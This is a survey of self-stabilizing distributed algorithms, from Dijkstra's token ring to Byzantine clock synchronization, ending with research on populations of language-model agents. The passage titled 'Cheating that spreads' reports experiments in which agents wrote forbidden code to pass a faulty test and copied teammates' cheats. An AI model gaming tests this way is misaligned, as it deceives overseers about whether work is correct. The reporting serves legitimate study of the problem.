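Dijkstra counts every state with exactly one privilege as legitimate, which gives 40 of the 256 states in this example. This definition violates requirement 4, because the ring can never return to some of these states, such as 1 1 3 3, after leaving them. *Self-stabilizing mutual exclusion on a ring, even if K = N* (Hoepman, 1999) avoids the problem with a narrower definition. In a legitimate state, the machines from the bottom up to some point hold a value a, and any remaining machines hold a − 1 modulo K. This leaves only the 16 states that the ring cycles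 through. Convergence holds under both definitions.

### Why the ring always converges

Suppose that K is greater than N, so there are at least as many values as machines.

At least one machine always has a privilege. If none of machines 1 to N has one, each of them holds the same value as its left neighbour, so all the values are equal. Then x₀ = x_N, which gives the bottom machine a privilege. A fault therefore cannot destroy the last privilege the way it can destroy a message.

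The number of privileges never rises. A move ends the machine's own privilege and can create one only at its right neighbour, the only other machine whose privilege depends on the changed value. The ring always has at least one privilege, so if there is only one, a move must pass it to the right neighbour, which proves closure.

The bottom machine must keep moving. Suppose that it stopped. Machine 1 could then move at most once, because after copying x₀ it has no privilege until x₀ changes. Machine 2 could move at most twice, once before and once after machine 1 moves, and in general machine i could move at most i times. After at most

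1 + 2 + … + N = N(N + 1)/2

moves, only the bottom machine would have a privilege, and the daemon would have to select it.

This argument holds even if the daemon is unfair and passes over a privilege for as long as there are others to select. In Dijkstra's 1973 account, the daemon could also select machines without a privilege, which had no effect, so he had to assume that it selected every machine again and again.

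The last step is to show that the extra privileges disappear. Machines 1 to N hold at most N different values. Since K is greater than N, at least one value v is missing from these machines. They only copy values, so v cannot appear among them until the bottom machine has it. The bottom machine goes through all the values in order, so it holds v after at most K − 1 moves.

The bottom machine then cannot move until machine N also holds v. To get there, v has to pass through machines 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each keeps v because its left neighbour also holds v. When v reaches machine N, every machine holds v and only the bottom machine has a privilege. For this reason, *Dijkstra's stabilizing token ring algorithm* compares the bottom machine to a gate.

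### How many values the machines need

The condition K > N is slightly stronger than necessary if only one machine moves at a time. In the manuscript of his 1974 paper, Dijkstra notes that K = N is enough in this case. This was evidently not well known, since Hoepman presented the same result in 1999 as contrary to common belief.

Hoepman's proof applies when N is at least 2. Between the bottom machine's first two moves, machine N copies the bottom machine's new value from machine N − 1, and at that moment all three machines hold it. The other N − 2 machines cannot hold all of the N − 1 remaining values, so at least one value is missing from the whole ring, and the argument about v applies as before.

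By this result, three values are enough for four machines, but two are not. *Dijkstra's stabilizing token ring algorithm* gives a sequence of moves that repeats forever with three privileges in every state:

1010 → 1011 → 1001 → 1101 → 0101 → 0100 → 0110 → 0010 → 1010

If the daemon can select several machines at once, K = N is no longer enough. For example, if three machines with two values start at 0 1 0 and all move at every step, they alternate forever between 0 1 0 and 1 0 1, and all three always have a privilege. With K > N, the ring converges even under this stronger daemon. PADEC, a library of proofs about self-stabilizing algorithms for the proof checker Coq, includes a proof of this.

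### How many moves it takes

Dijkstra's 1973 proof uses a different argument, which also helps to bound the number of moves. In this argument, a value is old if it is present when the bottom machine first moves, and new if the bottom machine creates it then or later. Copies of a new value are also new, even if they equal an old value.

Machine N can hold at most N old values in succession, its own and those of machines 1 to N − 1. The bottom machine needs a different value at machine N for each move, so it can move at most N times before a new value reaches machine N. The values it creates in these moves are all different, because K is at least N. The next time the bottom machine can move, machine N must hold a copy of the bottom machine's latest value. That value has passed through every machine, so the ring has already converged.

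The bottom machine therefore moves at most N times before convergence. Every other machine moves at most once more than its left neighbour, since it has to wait for that neighbour to change between its own moves. Machine i thus makes at most N + i moves, and adding these up gives

N(N + 1) + N(N + 1)/2 = 3N(N + 1)/2,

or 18 moves for four machines.

The exact maximum is a little lower. PADEC gives it for n machines as

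3n(n − 1)/2 − n − 1,

provided that n is at least 4 and K is at least n. For four machines this is 13, so the longer example above is as slow as possible. For 10 machines the maximum is 124, and for 100 machines it is 14,749. PADEC also constructs a start and an order of moves that reach the maximum for every such n. Three machines need at most three moves, while rings of one or two machines always have exactly one privilege.

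The maximum does not depend on K, so a larger range of values does not slow recovery. *Understanding Self-Stabilization in Distributed Systems* (Ghosh, 1990) gave an older estimate of order Kn², which grows as n³ even for the smallest K that its proof allows.

Most of this time comes from moving one machine at a time in an unhelpful order. If every machine with a privilege moves at every step, the ring converges within 2N steps. After N steps, machine N holds the value that the bottom machine had N steps earlier. The bottom machine cannot have gone through all K values in that time, so it can move only if its value has not changed at all, in which case every machine already holds it. Otherwise it has to wait, and its value fills the ring within another N steps. The start 2 0 3 2 takes five steps in this way:

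2032 → 3203 → 0320 → 1032 → 1103 → 1110

### Three states per machine

In a K-state ring of 1,000 machines, each machine needs about 1,000 possible values, or ten bits. Dijkstra's paper also contains algorithms with four and three states per machine, regardless of the ring's length. In the three-state version, both machine 0 and machine N, the top machine, have special rules. In the rules below, L and R are the values of the left and right neighbours, S is the machine's own value, and all additions are modulo 3.

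| Machine | Condition | New value |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom | S + 1 = R | S − 1 |
| Top | L = R and L + 1 ≠ S | L + 1 |
| Any other | S + 1 = L | L |
| Any other | S + 1 = R | R |

The top machine's right neighbour is the bottom machine. In a legitimate state, the privilege travels back and forth between these two machines instead of going around in a circle. With four machines, one round trip looks like this:

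0000 → 0001 → 0011 → 0111 → 2111 → 2211 → 2221 → 2220

The privilege moves from the top machine to the bottom one as the 1s spread left, and returns as the 2s spread right. The last move gives the top machine a new value, and the next trip begins.

Ghosh explains that privileges are easier to eliminate when they travel towards each other, because they can cancel when they meet. If they all travel the same way, the daemon can keep them apart indefinitely unless a special machine absorbs some of them.

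The three-state algorithm is harder to understand than the K-state one, and Dijkstra published a proof only later, in *A Belated Proof of Self-Stabilization*. Mittal and Garg (2001) showed in *A Rigorous Proof of O(n^2) Bound on the Number of Moves* that the number of moves before convergence grows at most as the square of the ring's length. To their knowledge, this was the first formal proof of that bound.

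### Reception

Dijkstra worked on the problem for months, alternately looking for a solution and trying to prove that none existed. *Self-stabilizing systems with distributed control*, a version of his paper that he finished in November 1973, gives no practical motivation. In the published paper, he wrote that the usefulness of self-stabilization was outside its scope, though he mentioned hearing that two computers with shared resources were using the K-state algorithm within weeks of its discovery. He left out the proofs and, quoting a colleague's comment on a draft, wrote that "the appreciation is left as an exercise for the reader."

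Few people read Dijkstra's paper at first. In 1983 the computer scientist Leslie Lamport gave an invited talk at the Symposium on Principles of Distributed Computing (PODC), later published as *Solved Problems, Unsolved Problems and Non-Problems in Concurrency* (Lamport, 1984). He asked everyone interested in fault tolerance to raise their hands, and then to lower them if they had not read the paper. Most of the hands went down. Lamport called it "Dijkstra's most brilliant work" and a milestone in fault tolerance, even though the term "fault tolerance" never appears in it.

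Self-stabilization then became an active research field, which *Proving the Herman-Protocol Conjecture* (2015) also attributes partly to Lamport's talk. Researchers have since designed self-stabilizing algorithms for many other tasks. One, by Dolev and colleagues, builds a tree of shortest routes from one machine to all the others in a network. Altisen and Bozga (2025), in *Revisited Convergence of Dolev et al's BFS Spanning Tree Algorithm*, used PADEC to check a proof that this algorithm converges under an unfair daemon.

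Dijkstra's paper won the PODC Influential Paper Award in July 2002. The award honours work whose importance has been clear for at least ten years. Lamport wrote the citation, which PODC published, and in it he counts his 1983 remarks among his most important contributions to computer science because they helped others rediscover the paper. *The Distributed Prize* (2023) recounts that Dijkstra died a month after the award and that the organisers renamed it after him. PODC now awards the prize jointly with DISC, another conference on distributed computing, according to DISC's *Dijkstra Prize* page.

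## Self-stabilization with identical machines, continuing faults and malicious machines

Dijkstra's guarantee for the token ring assumes that one machine follows a different rule from the rest, that faults eventually stop, and that every machine follows its rule from then on. Later researchers dropped these assumptions one at a time, usually accepting some drawback in exchange.

### Identical machines

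The machines in Dijkstra's ring could not all be identical, a discovery he called crucial in 1974. Suppose that six machines follow the same deterministic rule and start in the states a b c a b c, so that opposite machines match. If machine 1 has a privilege, machine 4 has one too, because it reads the same values. The daemon selects machine 1 and then machine 4. Since they are not neighbours, the first move does not change what machine 4 reads, and both end up in the same new state. Opposite machines match again, so the daemon can continue this way forever.

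After each pair of moves, the privileges come in pairs, so there cannot be exactly one. There may be exactly one between the two moves of a pair, but that state is not legitimate either, because the second move leads to a state that does not have exactly one privilege.

The same strategy works on every ring of composite size, since the daemon can move groups of equally spaced machines. If the size is prime, the only repeating pattern has all machines in the same state. As soon as one of them moves, its neighbours read a new state, which breaks the symmetry.

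Burns and Pachl showed in 1988 that identical machines can stabilize on a ring of prime size if one machine moves at a time. Fich and Johnen explain the idea in *A Space Optimal, Deterministic, Self-Stabilizing, Leader Election Algorithm for Unidirectional Rings*. A token's strength is its distance from the preceding token, and a machine gives up its token if the preceding token is stronger.

For example, suppose that seven machines, numbered 0 to 6, have tokens at 0, 2 and 4, ignoring that tokens also travel. Their strengths are 3, 2 and 2, so the token at 2 disappears. The token at 4 now has strength 4, so the token at 0, with strength 3, disappears too. On a ring of six, the same three tokens would all have strength 2 and none would disappear. Several tokens can be equally spaced only if their number divides the size of the ring. If that size is prime, every machine must have a token.

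In Burns and Pachl's basic protocol for a ring of n machines, each machine stores two numbers between 1 and n: its distance from the preceding token and that token's strength. With 101 machines, this gives each machine 10,201 possible states. Fich and Johnen's related leader-election algorithm stores the two numbers alternately in one variable and needs only 10n states, or 1,010. No deterministic self-stabilizing algorithm can elect a leader with fewer than n states per machine on a one-way ring, where each machine reads only its left neighbour. If machines can read both neighbours, a fixed number of states is enough for every ring of prime size.

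If all the machines move at once, a prime size no longer helps. Identical machines that start in the same state then read the same values and stay identical. Random choices solve this problem. In Herman's protocol, each machine on a ring of odd size holds one bit, and it has a token if its bit equals its left neighbour's. At every step, each machine with a token tosses a coin to decide whether to flip its bit. Five machines might develop as follows:

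start: 0 0 0 0 0

machines 2 and 3 flip: 0 1 1 0 0

machine 5 flips: 0 1 1 0 1

At the start all five machines have tokens, then only machines 1, 3 and 5 do, and finally only machine 3. Flipping a bit passes the token to the right, and two tokens that meet on one machine cancel. The bits change value an even number of times around any ring, so a ring of odd size always has an odd number of tokens, and the last one cannot disappear.

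The ring converges with probability 1, but there is no fixed limit on how long this takes, because the coin flips can keep tokens apart for any length of time. *Proving the Herman-Protocol Conjecture* shows that the expected time for N machines is at most 4N²/27 steps, which is 1,452 steps for 99 machines. It also shows that three equally spaced tokens are the worst start, even compared with starts that have more tokens.

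*Informative Trains* (Blin, Gay and Ziccardi, 2026) also uses randomness, and lets identical machines elect a leader on a network of any shape. The number of bits each machine needs grows only as log log n, where n is the number of machines. Leaders send "trains" of bits that together form a counter, which increases as the train travels. If there is no leader, the counters eventually overflow, and machines that detect this become leaders. If there are several leaders, each occasionally marks a train at random, and a leader that receives another's marked train resigns. The machines must run in step and know roughly the logarithm of n. If their estimate is good, the election takes at most on the order of n³ log n rounds, with high probability.

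### Faults that keep coming

A guarantee of recovery after the last fault is of little use if another fault usually occurs before the system has recovered. For example, Dijkstra's K-state ring recovers within 2n steps if all its n machines move at once. If each machine suffers a transient fault once in a million steps on average, a larger ring has faults more often and also takes longer to recover.

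| Machines | Average steps between faults | Recovery time, at most | Chance of no new fault in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 200 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 14% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 20,000 | about 10⁻⁸⁷ |

The two times are equal at about 700 machines. Well beyond that size, the theorem is still true but is almost no help in predicting what the ring does. Slides for the University of Illinois course *Computer Science 425 Distributed Systems* limit the guarantee to systems whose average time between failures is much longer than their recovery time. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) makes the same point about programs that keep a fixed number of servers running. They should recover from a wave of crashes of any size, but they fail if disturbances come faster than they can compensate.

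Gács's automaton withstands continuing noise because it repairs small damage quickly and needs slow repairs only after rare, large bursts. But in Dijkstra's ring, even a single wrong value in the middle passes from machine to machine until it reaches the end.

Time-adaptive protocols are designed to recover faster when there are fewer faults. Kutten's *On Time Adaptivity and Stabilization* describes one for a basic task in which every machine keeps a copy of the same bit. If a fault corrupts f machines, and f is less than half of the total, every visible copy is correct again in time proportional to f.

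Correcting faults is difficult because a correct machine can be surrounded by wrong ones. Suppose a machine holds 0 while all others within distance 10 hold 1. For ten steps, it cannot distinguish a network where it alone is wrong from one where only its surroundings are wrong. Because a single fault must disappear quickly, the machine has to change to 1 almost at once in either case. If its surroundings were wrong, it has to change back later, so it must keep a record of its original 0.

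Each machine therefore keeps two bits, a visible one that changes quickly and a hidden one that changes slowly. The hidden bits take time proportional to the network's diameter, the largest distance between any two machines, to recover fully. Kutten treats this as the minimum time between faults for the guarantee to hold. On a line of 1,000 machines, the visible effect of one fault disappears after a few steps, but the protocol needs roughly a thousand steps before it is ready for the next fault. Kutten reports that no protocol can improve on either time by more than a constant factor.

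A k-stabilizing system has to recover only if at most k machines are corrupted. Genolini and Tixeuil, in *k-stabilization is Strictly Stronger than Self-stabilization*, show that if k is at most (n − 1)/8, identical machines can run a deterministic token ring of any size n, including the composite sizes for which self-stabilization is impossible. A fault would have to corrupt half the ring to create a second token exactly opposite the first, and the limit on k excludes this.

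In one ring whose machines move in step, a token travels at full speed only if the k machines behind it are in order. Tokens created by faults are slower, so a genuine token catches up with and removes them. With 801 machines, the ring can recover from up to 100 faults, in time proportional to the number that occurred.

### Malicious machines

Byzantine machines never recover and may send different messages to different neighbours. *Self-Stabilization*, lecture notes from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, sets the goal of recovering even if transient faults hit every machine and fewer than a third of them then stay faulty permanently.

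The standard test case is clock synchronization, where all correct machines must produce regular pulses at almost the same time. Each machine can send messages to every other, and messages arrive within a known time. *Self-stabilising Byzantine Clock Synchronisation is Almost as Easy as Consensus* (Lenzen and Rybicki, 2017) points out that the problem is trivial without permanent faults, because all machines can follow a designated leader. With Byzantine machines, it at first seemed very hard and perhaps impossible. *Self-stabilizing clock synchronization in the presence of Byzantine faults* (Dolev and Welch, 2004) showed that n machines can synchronize when any f < n/3 of them are Byzantine, using a randomized algorithm whose expected time is exponential in f.

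An example with three machines shows why the fraction of Byzantine machines matters. A and B are correct, but a transient fault has left A's counter at 3 and B's at 7. The third machine, C, is Byzantine and sends A whatever a correct machine at 3 would send, and B whatever a correct machine at 7 would send. A receives the same messages as in a system where A and C are correct and already agree, and B is Byzantine. A must carry on counting from 3 in that system, so it also does here. B carries on from 7 for the same reason, and the two never agree. The same argument applies to three groups of f machines, so 3f machines are not enough to tolerate f Byzantine ones.

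With four machines, a correct machine can require three matching reports, counting its own, before it accepts a value. Any two sets of three machines share at least two machines. At least one of these is correct and reports the same value to everyone, so two correct machines cannot accept different values.

Digital signatures normally relax this limit. The algorithms in *Synchronizing Clocks in the Presence of Faults* (Lamport and Melliar-Smith, 1985) need 3m + 1 machines to handle m faults without signatures, but only 2m + 1 with them. However, *Early-Stabilizing Counting* (Lenzen and Loss, 2026) warns that transient faults could reveal any secret the machines shared in advance, so a self-stabilizing system cannot rely on such secrets. It also requires the program itself to survive these faults, for example by being stored in more resilient memory.

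### How fast the clocks can recover

A consensus procedure could make all correct machines adopt one value, and it would change nothing if they already agreed. But to start it together, they would need the common clock they are trying to establish. Lenzen and Loss follow earlier work in splitting the machines into two halves, each of which first builds its own clock by the same method, down to single machines that just count. If fewer than a third of all machines are faulty, then in at least one half fewer than a third are faulty, and that half has a working clock to time the consensus. The machines can't tell which half that is, so they also filter both clocks to limit the harm a bad one can do.

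Designs of this kind have reduced the recovery time from exponential to linear in f without randomness. Lenzen and Rybicki's randomized version recovers in time on the order of log f with high probability, if the Byzantine machines cannot read messages between correct ones.

In November 2026, Rybicki's *Self-stabilising approximate clock synchronisation requires linear time* proved that deterministic designs cannot do fundamentally better. If the correct machines may pulse up to σ rounds apart, no deterministic algorithm with finitely many states can guarantee recovery within ⌊f/2⌋ − 2σ rounds. For example, when f = 100 and σ = 1, recovery within 48 rounds cannot be guaranteed. The bound holds even if faulty machines only crash and all clocks run at exactly the same speed. It answers a question open for over two decades.

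Without self-stabilization, the time needed for approximate synchronization does not depend on f, so the extra time comes from the combination of both kinds of fault. Rybicki relates the difficulty to agreement on a circle. Machines with different values on a line can all move towards the middle, but clocks that show 12, 4 and 8 have no middle.

Lenzen and Loss give an algorithm that recovers faster when fewer machines are faulty. It numbers the rounds of a system of n machines that already have a common pulse. It tolerates up to t Byzantine machines, where t is just under n/3, and its recovery time is proportional to f + 1, where f is the number of machines that are actually Byzantine.

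Fast recovery also limits how many machines are out of order at once. Suppose that 301 machines can tolerate 100 faulty ones, and that each suffers a transient fault with a probability of 1% per round. If a machine takes 101 rounds to recover, more than 100 are likely to be out of order after about 41 rounds, and the guarantee no longer holds. If it takes 10 rounds, only about 29 are out of order at a time. Lenzen and Loss make this argument with a fault probability of 9/n. That is too high for their fast-recovery case, because about 63% of the machines would suffer a fault within the t/3 rounds they consider, but a probability of 3/n would work.

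*Self-Stabilizing Replicated State Machine Coping with Byzantine and Recurring Transient Faults* (Dolev, Hendin and colleagues, 2025) allows transient faults to continue indefinitely. The machines repeatedly agree on a number, such as a market price, while just under a third of them are Byzantine and transient faults corrupt up to about a sixth more in every round. They first agree on a list of everyone's proposals and then take the median. Fewer than half of the proposals are faulty, so the median lies within the range of the correct ones. The protocol assumes that all machines receive the same numbered pulses, which a self-stabilizing clock would have to supply.

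In large networks where machines communicate only with neighbours, a weaker goal may be more realistic. *Local Distributed Computation under Crash Failures* (2026) describes strict stabilization, which guarantees eventual correct behaviour only for machines far enough from the Byzantine ones.

### What no machine can know

Beauquier, Pilard and Rozoy (2005) state that a self-stabilizing algorithm cannot detect by itself that it has stabilized. Suppose a machine signals that the system has stabilized whenever it enters some state s. A transient fault can put this machine into state s while leaving the others in disorder, so the signal would be false. The machine also cannot wait for the maximum recovery time to pass, because it has no reliable record of when the last fault occurred, and a fault may have changed its record of how long it has waited.

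Detecting an error can be easier. Varghese (1992), in *Self-Stabilization by Local Checking and Correction*, studies protocols in which every bad state of the whole system shows up on at least one link between neighbours. Dijkstra's ring has this property if K > N and the legitimate states are only those that the ring cycles through. In the state 2 0 3 2 with K = 4, the link between machines 0 and 1 is out of order, because machine 1 should hold either 2 or 1. With K = 3, the state 1 0 2 1 gives all four machines a privilege, yet each link on its own could belong to a legitimate state. Even when every bad state shows up on some link, a machine that finds its own links in order cannot tell whether distant links are in order too.

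An outside observer can do more. Lin and Simon proposed placing an observing process at every machine. Beauquier and colleagues proved that one observer is enough if the network has a distinguished machine and the problem has a self-stabilizing solution in which all machines move in step. The observer always announces success eventually, and never too early. But it has to be safe from the faults it watches for, since it could, like a machine, make a false announcement if corrupted.

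## Experiments with populations of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program that sends text to a large language model and acts on the reply. The text usually contains the agent's instructions, some of its history and whatever it can see of other agents. Several research groups have let many agents interact with little or no central control. The agents resemble cells in a cellular automaton in that they usually all run the same model, and most errors change the text an agent works from, not the model. But nobody can write down the rule the model follows, and the same text can produce different replies because the program chooses words partly at random. Researchers therefore have to measure whether a local error shrinks, persists or grows.

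### Agreeing on a letter

In the naming game, each agent tries to choose the same name as its partner. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran the game with 24 agents in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*. At each step, the program picks two agents at random, and each chooses one of ten letters. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points; otherwise, both lose 50. An agent sees only its own last five interactions, and its instructions do not mention a larger population.

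Whole populations nevertheless settled on a single letter. For three of the four models, Llama-3-70B, Llama-3.1-70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, populations did so within about 15 population rounds, a unit of time that grows with the number of agents. Populations of Llama-2-70B agents took longer. Populations of 200 agents needed about as many rounds as small ones.

All the letters are equally good, but some won much more often than others. To find out why, the researchers reduced the choice to Q and M. Llama-3.1 agents with no history chose M 50.8% of the time, which is no clear preference. After two interactions, a preference appeared:

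| What the agent remembers | Chance that it now chooses the other letter |
|---|---|
| Two successes with M | 0.1% |
| Two successes with Q | 1.1% |
| A success with M, then a partner who chose Q | 84% |
| A success with Q, then a partner who chose M | 94% |

At this stage, an error can pass from one agent to another instead of disappearing. Suppose that two agents have only ever succeeded with M, and one of them picks Q by chance. Agents tend to adopt their partner's letter after a failure, so the partner will probably switch to Q, and the agent that picked Q will probably return to M. Agents also leave Q more readily than M in both situations, which has much the same effect as biased noise.

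Critics argued that such results cannot be distinguished from data leakage, since the models' training data may have included descriptions of the naming game. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that this objection does not account for the collective bias that initially unbiased agents develop, or for the ability of small minorities to overturn a convention. Flint Ashery and colleagues also found biased agreement when they replaced the letters with random six-character strings.

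### A minority that never switches

Flint Ashery and colleagues tested how firmly a population holds its convention. They started with all agents agreeing on one letter, with every agent's memory filled with it, and then added committed agents, which always choose the other letter. Committed agents never correct themselves, so they resemble permanent faults more than transient ones.

The population stayed in a mixed state when the number of committed agents was below a critical value, and every agent adopted the committed agents' letter when it was above. The critical share ranged from 2% (one agent in 48) for Llama-3-70B to 67% for Llama-2-70B. Overturning the letter the model was biased towards took more committed agents. Comparable experiments with people had found a threshold of about 25%.

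Llama-3.1 populations that started with Q switched to M without any committed agents. They ended up with M whether they started with Q or M, so they failed the test for keeping a bit with this pair of letters.

The paper states that populations otherwise keep an established convention indefinitely, but no finite experiment can show this. If every agent always has some chance of choosing either letter, a finite population must eventually lose its convention, as a finite noisy automaton does. For most models, the test counted only takeovers within 30 population rounds, so a slower loss below the critical share remains possible.

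Any two agents could meet in these experiments, so errors could not form islands with an inside and an edge. Such islands require a network in which each agent has fixed neighbours.

### Neighbours who agree and groups that do not

*Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2026) reports 432 runs of the naming game on eight networks of 16 agents, each with three neighbours. The agents ran Gemini 2.0 Flash, chose among ten letters and remembered their last 2, 5 or 10 interactions. One randomly chosen pair of neighbours interacted at a time. Each run lasted 1,600 interactions, or about 200 per agent.

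Four of the networks have short paths between all agents. The other four consist of more tightly knit groups with longer paths between them. The paper calls these networks "centralized", but they have no controller. The table gives the share of successful interactions at the end of a run and how many interactions it took for the number of surviving letters to settle.

| Memory | Success, short paths | Success, tight groups | Settled after, short paths | Settled after, tight groups |
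|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.6% | 94.2% | 419 | 926 |
| 10 | 85.2% | 89.1% | 615 | 190 |

Most interactions can succeed even when the network as a whole disagrees. Sixteen agents with three neighbours each have 24 links between them. If two groups use different letters and only two links connect them, the other 22 links join agents that agree, and 92% of interactions succeed. Tightly knit networks consistently kept more letters in use, and longer memories increased the number in both kinds of network. Agents that connected different groups had the lowest success rates.

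The agents' choices fit fairly well with a rule of picking the letter that recent partners have chosen most often. This rule is a vote over the recent past, and like the symmetric vote on a lattice, it can leave two neighboring regions in disagreement. The pattern may not be specific to Gemini. When Mehdizadeh and Hilbert gave 240 of the recorded histories to Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, they chose the same letter as Gemini about 95% and 94% of the time, respectively.

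Disagreement therefore persisted in many runs, although nobody introduced an error after the agents had settled. It is less clear whether the disagreement would have lasted, because the paper defines settling by comparison with the last 50 interactions of the same run, which can't show whether groups would have merged if the run had continued.

### Majorities that dissolve

The agents in the naming game had no reason to prefer one letter to another. When a question has a correct answer, a majority can break up because its members find their mistake. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three agents answer a mathematical problem with 17, 17 and 13. After they exchange their reasoning, their answers are 13, 17 and 13, so the majority now has the correct answer, 13.

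This system is not free of central control. The agents elect a leader, which collects their answers and sends them back to everyone. But the experiments do measure how often an agent changes its answer after reading another's reasoning. Ruan and colleagues paired a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, with a strong one, DeepSeek-R1, on three sets of test questions:

| Test | Llama: answers changed | Llama: accuracy | DeepSeek: answers changed | DeepSeek: accuracy |
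|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 17 of 100 | 88% → 96% | 1 of 100 | 98% → 98% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 64 of 100 | 43% → 79% | 1 of 100 | 62% → 63% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 70 of 90 | 3% → 54% | 10 of 90 | 70% → 72% |

Errors shrank here but did not disappear, and the strong model rarely adopted the weak one's mistakes. The system's guarantees assume that an agent's revised answer is at least as good as the best one it has read. But on AIME, DeepSeek solved 70% of the problems and Llama solved only 54% after reading DeepSeek's answers, so Llama read a correct solution and still got the answer wrong on at least 16% of the problems.

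Stopping at the first majority is risky for the same reason. With three agents on GSM8K, accuracy was 85% if the system stopped as soon as two agreed, and about 98% if the same answer had to keep its majority for two rounds. Requiring a majority for three or four rounds took longer and did not improve accuracy. The system stops after at most five rounds by default, so the experiments do not show whether a correct majority would survive a long discussion.

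### A learned local rule

In *Waggle*, Zou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, on decisions by the larger GPT-4o. Every agent in the population runs this same trained model as its local rule. An agent sees its own data, its current commitment and short records from its neighbours, but no names, roles or population size. In a single reply, it chooses an action, may send records to neighbours, and may make or revise a commitment.

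One set of tasks, Silo-Bench, divides the information needed for an answer among the agents, each of which has three links. Populations of 16 agents solved 86.3% of these tasks, those of 32 solved 79.0% and those of 64 solved 58.2%. On the hardest tasks, success fell from 76.6% to 17.1%. In the largest population, a hand-written local rule solved only 15% of tasks overall.

To test recovery, Zou and colleagues let the agents commit to an answer and then gave some of them evidence against it. The agents recovered if they reopened the old commitment and built a new one that the new evidence supported. Training by imitation alone gave a recovery rate of 80.0%. The full method also trains the model to make the same decision when the labels around it change, and to predict how its surroundings will develop. This raised the rate to 88.5%, a gain of 8.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval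 2 to 15).

In one run, 32 agents were pursuing a target on a grid when the target moved. After two rounds, commitments to the new position outnumbered commitments to the old one, and the burst of corrections subsided after about five rounds.

Much of this ability comes from the runtime, an ordinary program that surrounds the model and does not learn. The runtime checks that a new record matches the agent's own evidence. Agents cannot strengthen a record by passing it on, and each relay shortens its remaining lifetime, which is at most eight steps. A false record therefore expires unless some agent has evidence for it. The runtime also lets agents revoke their commitments.

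The following results come from 40 test cases with 32 or 64 agents, with one change at a time.

| Change | Recoveries out of 40 |
|---|---|
| None | 36 |
| GPT-4o makes the decisions | 38 |
| Untrained Qwen3-4B makes the decisions | 23 |
| Hand-written rule makes the decisions | 14 |
| Old records do not fade | 33 |
| Runtime does not handle conflicts | 0 |
| Agents cannot revoke commitments | 0 |
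| 10% of messages lost | 33 |
| 20% of messages lost | 30 |
| 10% of agents suspended for two updates | 32 |

The two zeros are less informative than they look because recovery, by definition, requires a conflict to reopen a commitment. That cannot happen if the runtime ignores conflicts or makes commitments permanent. The other rows show that the choice of model matters even with the same runtime, and that recovery becomes gradually less reliable as more messages are lost.

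Identical agents also face the symmetry problem of Dijkstra's ring. On a leader-election task with 8 or 16 agents, the average score rose from 0.50 to 0.80 when each agent received a random priority. Almost all the gain came from networks in which no agent initially differed from all the others.

In most of these cases the outdated commitment disappeared, after about 4.5 rounds on average. But the agents could use fresh evidence to tell which commitment was wrong, whereas a cell at the edge of an island has no such evidence. The evidence also changed only once in each run, and Zou and colleagues did not test agents that deliberately send false records.

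### Cheating that spreads

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied an error that agents copy from each other. In 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial models, each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so a correct program would fail it. An agent could respond honestly, by accepting the failure or reporting the faulty test, or cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer needed to pass, which the instructions forbade.

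Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% cheated after the record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. The label affected how often agents copied a cheat, but rejection did not prevent copying. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. The choice of model made the largest difference. Agents running Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where they saw an accepted cheat.

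The network experiment resembles a cellular automaton more closely. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with six neighbours. Some networks were 16 × 16 triangular lattices with opposite edges joined, and others had randomly rearranged links. In each network, one planted agent always cheated, 64 planted agents always submitted correct code, and the other 191 were free to choose. Over five rounds, agents saw their neighbours' unlabelled code from the previous round.

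On the first problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others.

The planted cheater cannot have caused most of this. Only six agents in each network could see its code at first, about 3% of those free to choose, so most of the first 11% must have cheated without seeing a cheat. Vaid ran a separate experiment to explain such cases. Of the agents that saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14% cheated, while none of those with an empty record did. The 2% figure therefore probably averages over very different situations, and the gap between 2% and 44% does not measure copying alone.

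Other experiments give better evidence for copying, because Vaid controlled what each agent saw. When the shared record contained an unlabelled cheat, 54 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 in a similar test with an empty record.

On a second programming problem, the cheat did not spread, and all 3,055 submissions by free agents followed the rule. Whether the same kind of local error spreads can therefore depend on the task.

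Even on the first problem, cheating was still increasing when the experiment stopped after five rounds, so the results don't show where the growth would have ended. Influence travels one place per round on the lattice, so the planted cheat could have affected at most 60 other agents by then and would have needed at least nine rounds to reach every agent.

Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating by posting warnings that the test was faulty. In the networks, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% with warnings and 30% without. In teams that saw one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 with one warning and 2 with two. Warnings were much less effective once the record had marked the cheat as accepted, and 82% of agents still cheated.

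Vaid also tested whether agents that had seen an accepted cheat would keep cheating on a new problem with an empty record. In the same conversation, 70% did, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate fell to 39%. The tendency to cheat thus seems to persist mainly through the text of the conversation, and replacing the agent removes most of it.

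### Lifetime, population size and error rate

None of these studies measures how long a population keeps a shared goal, or how that time depends on the number of agents or their error rate. Flint Ashery and colleagues varied the population size to see how quickly agents reach a convention. Zou and colleagues measured task success in populations of up to 128 agents, and varied message loss only when testing recovery from a single change.

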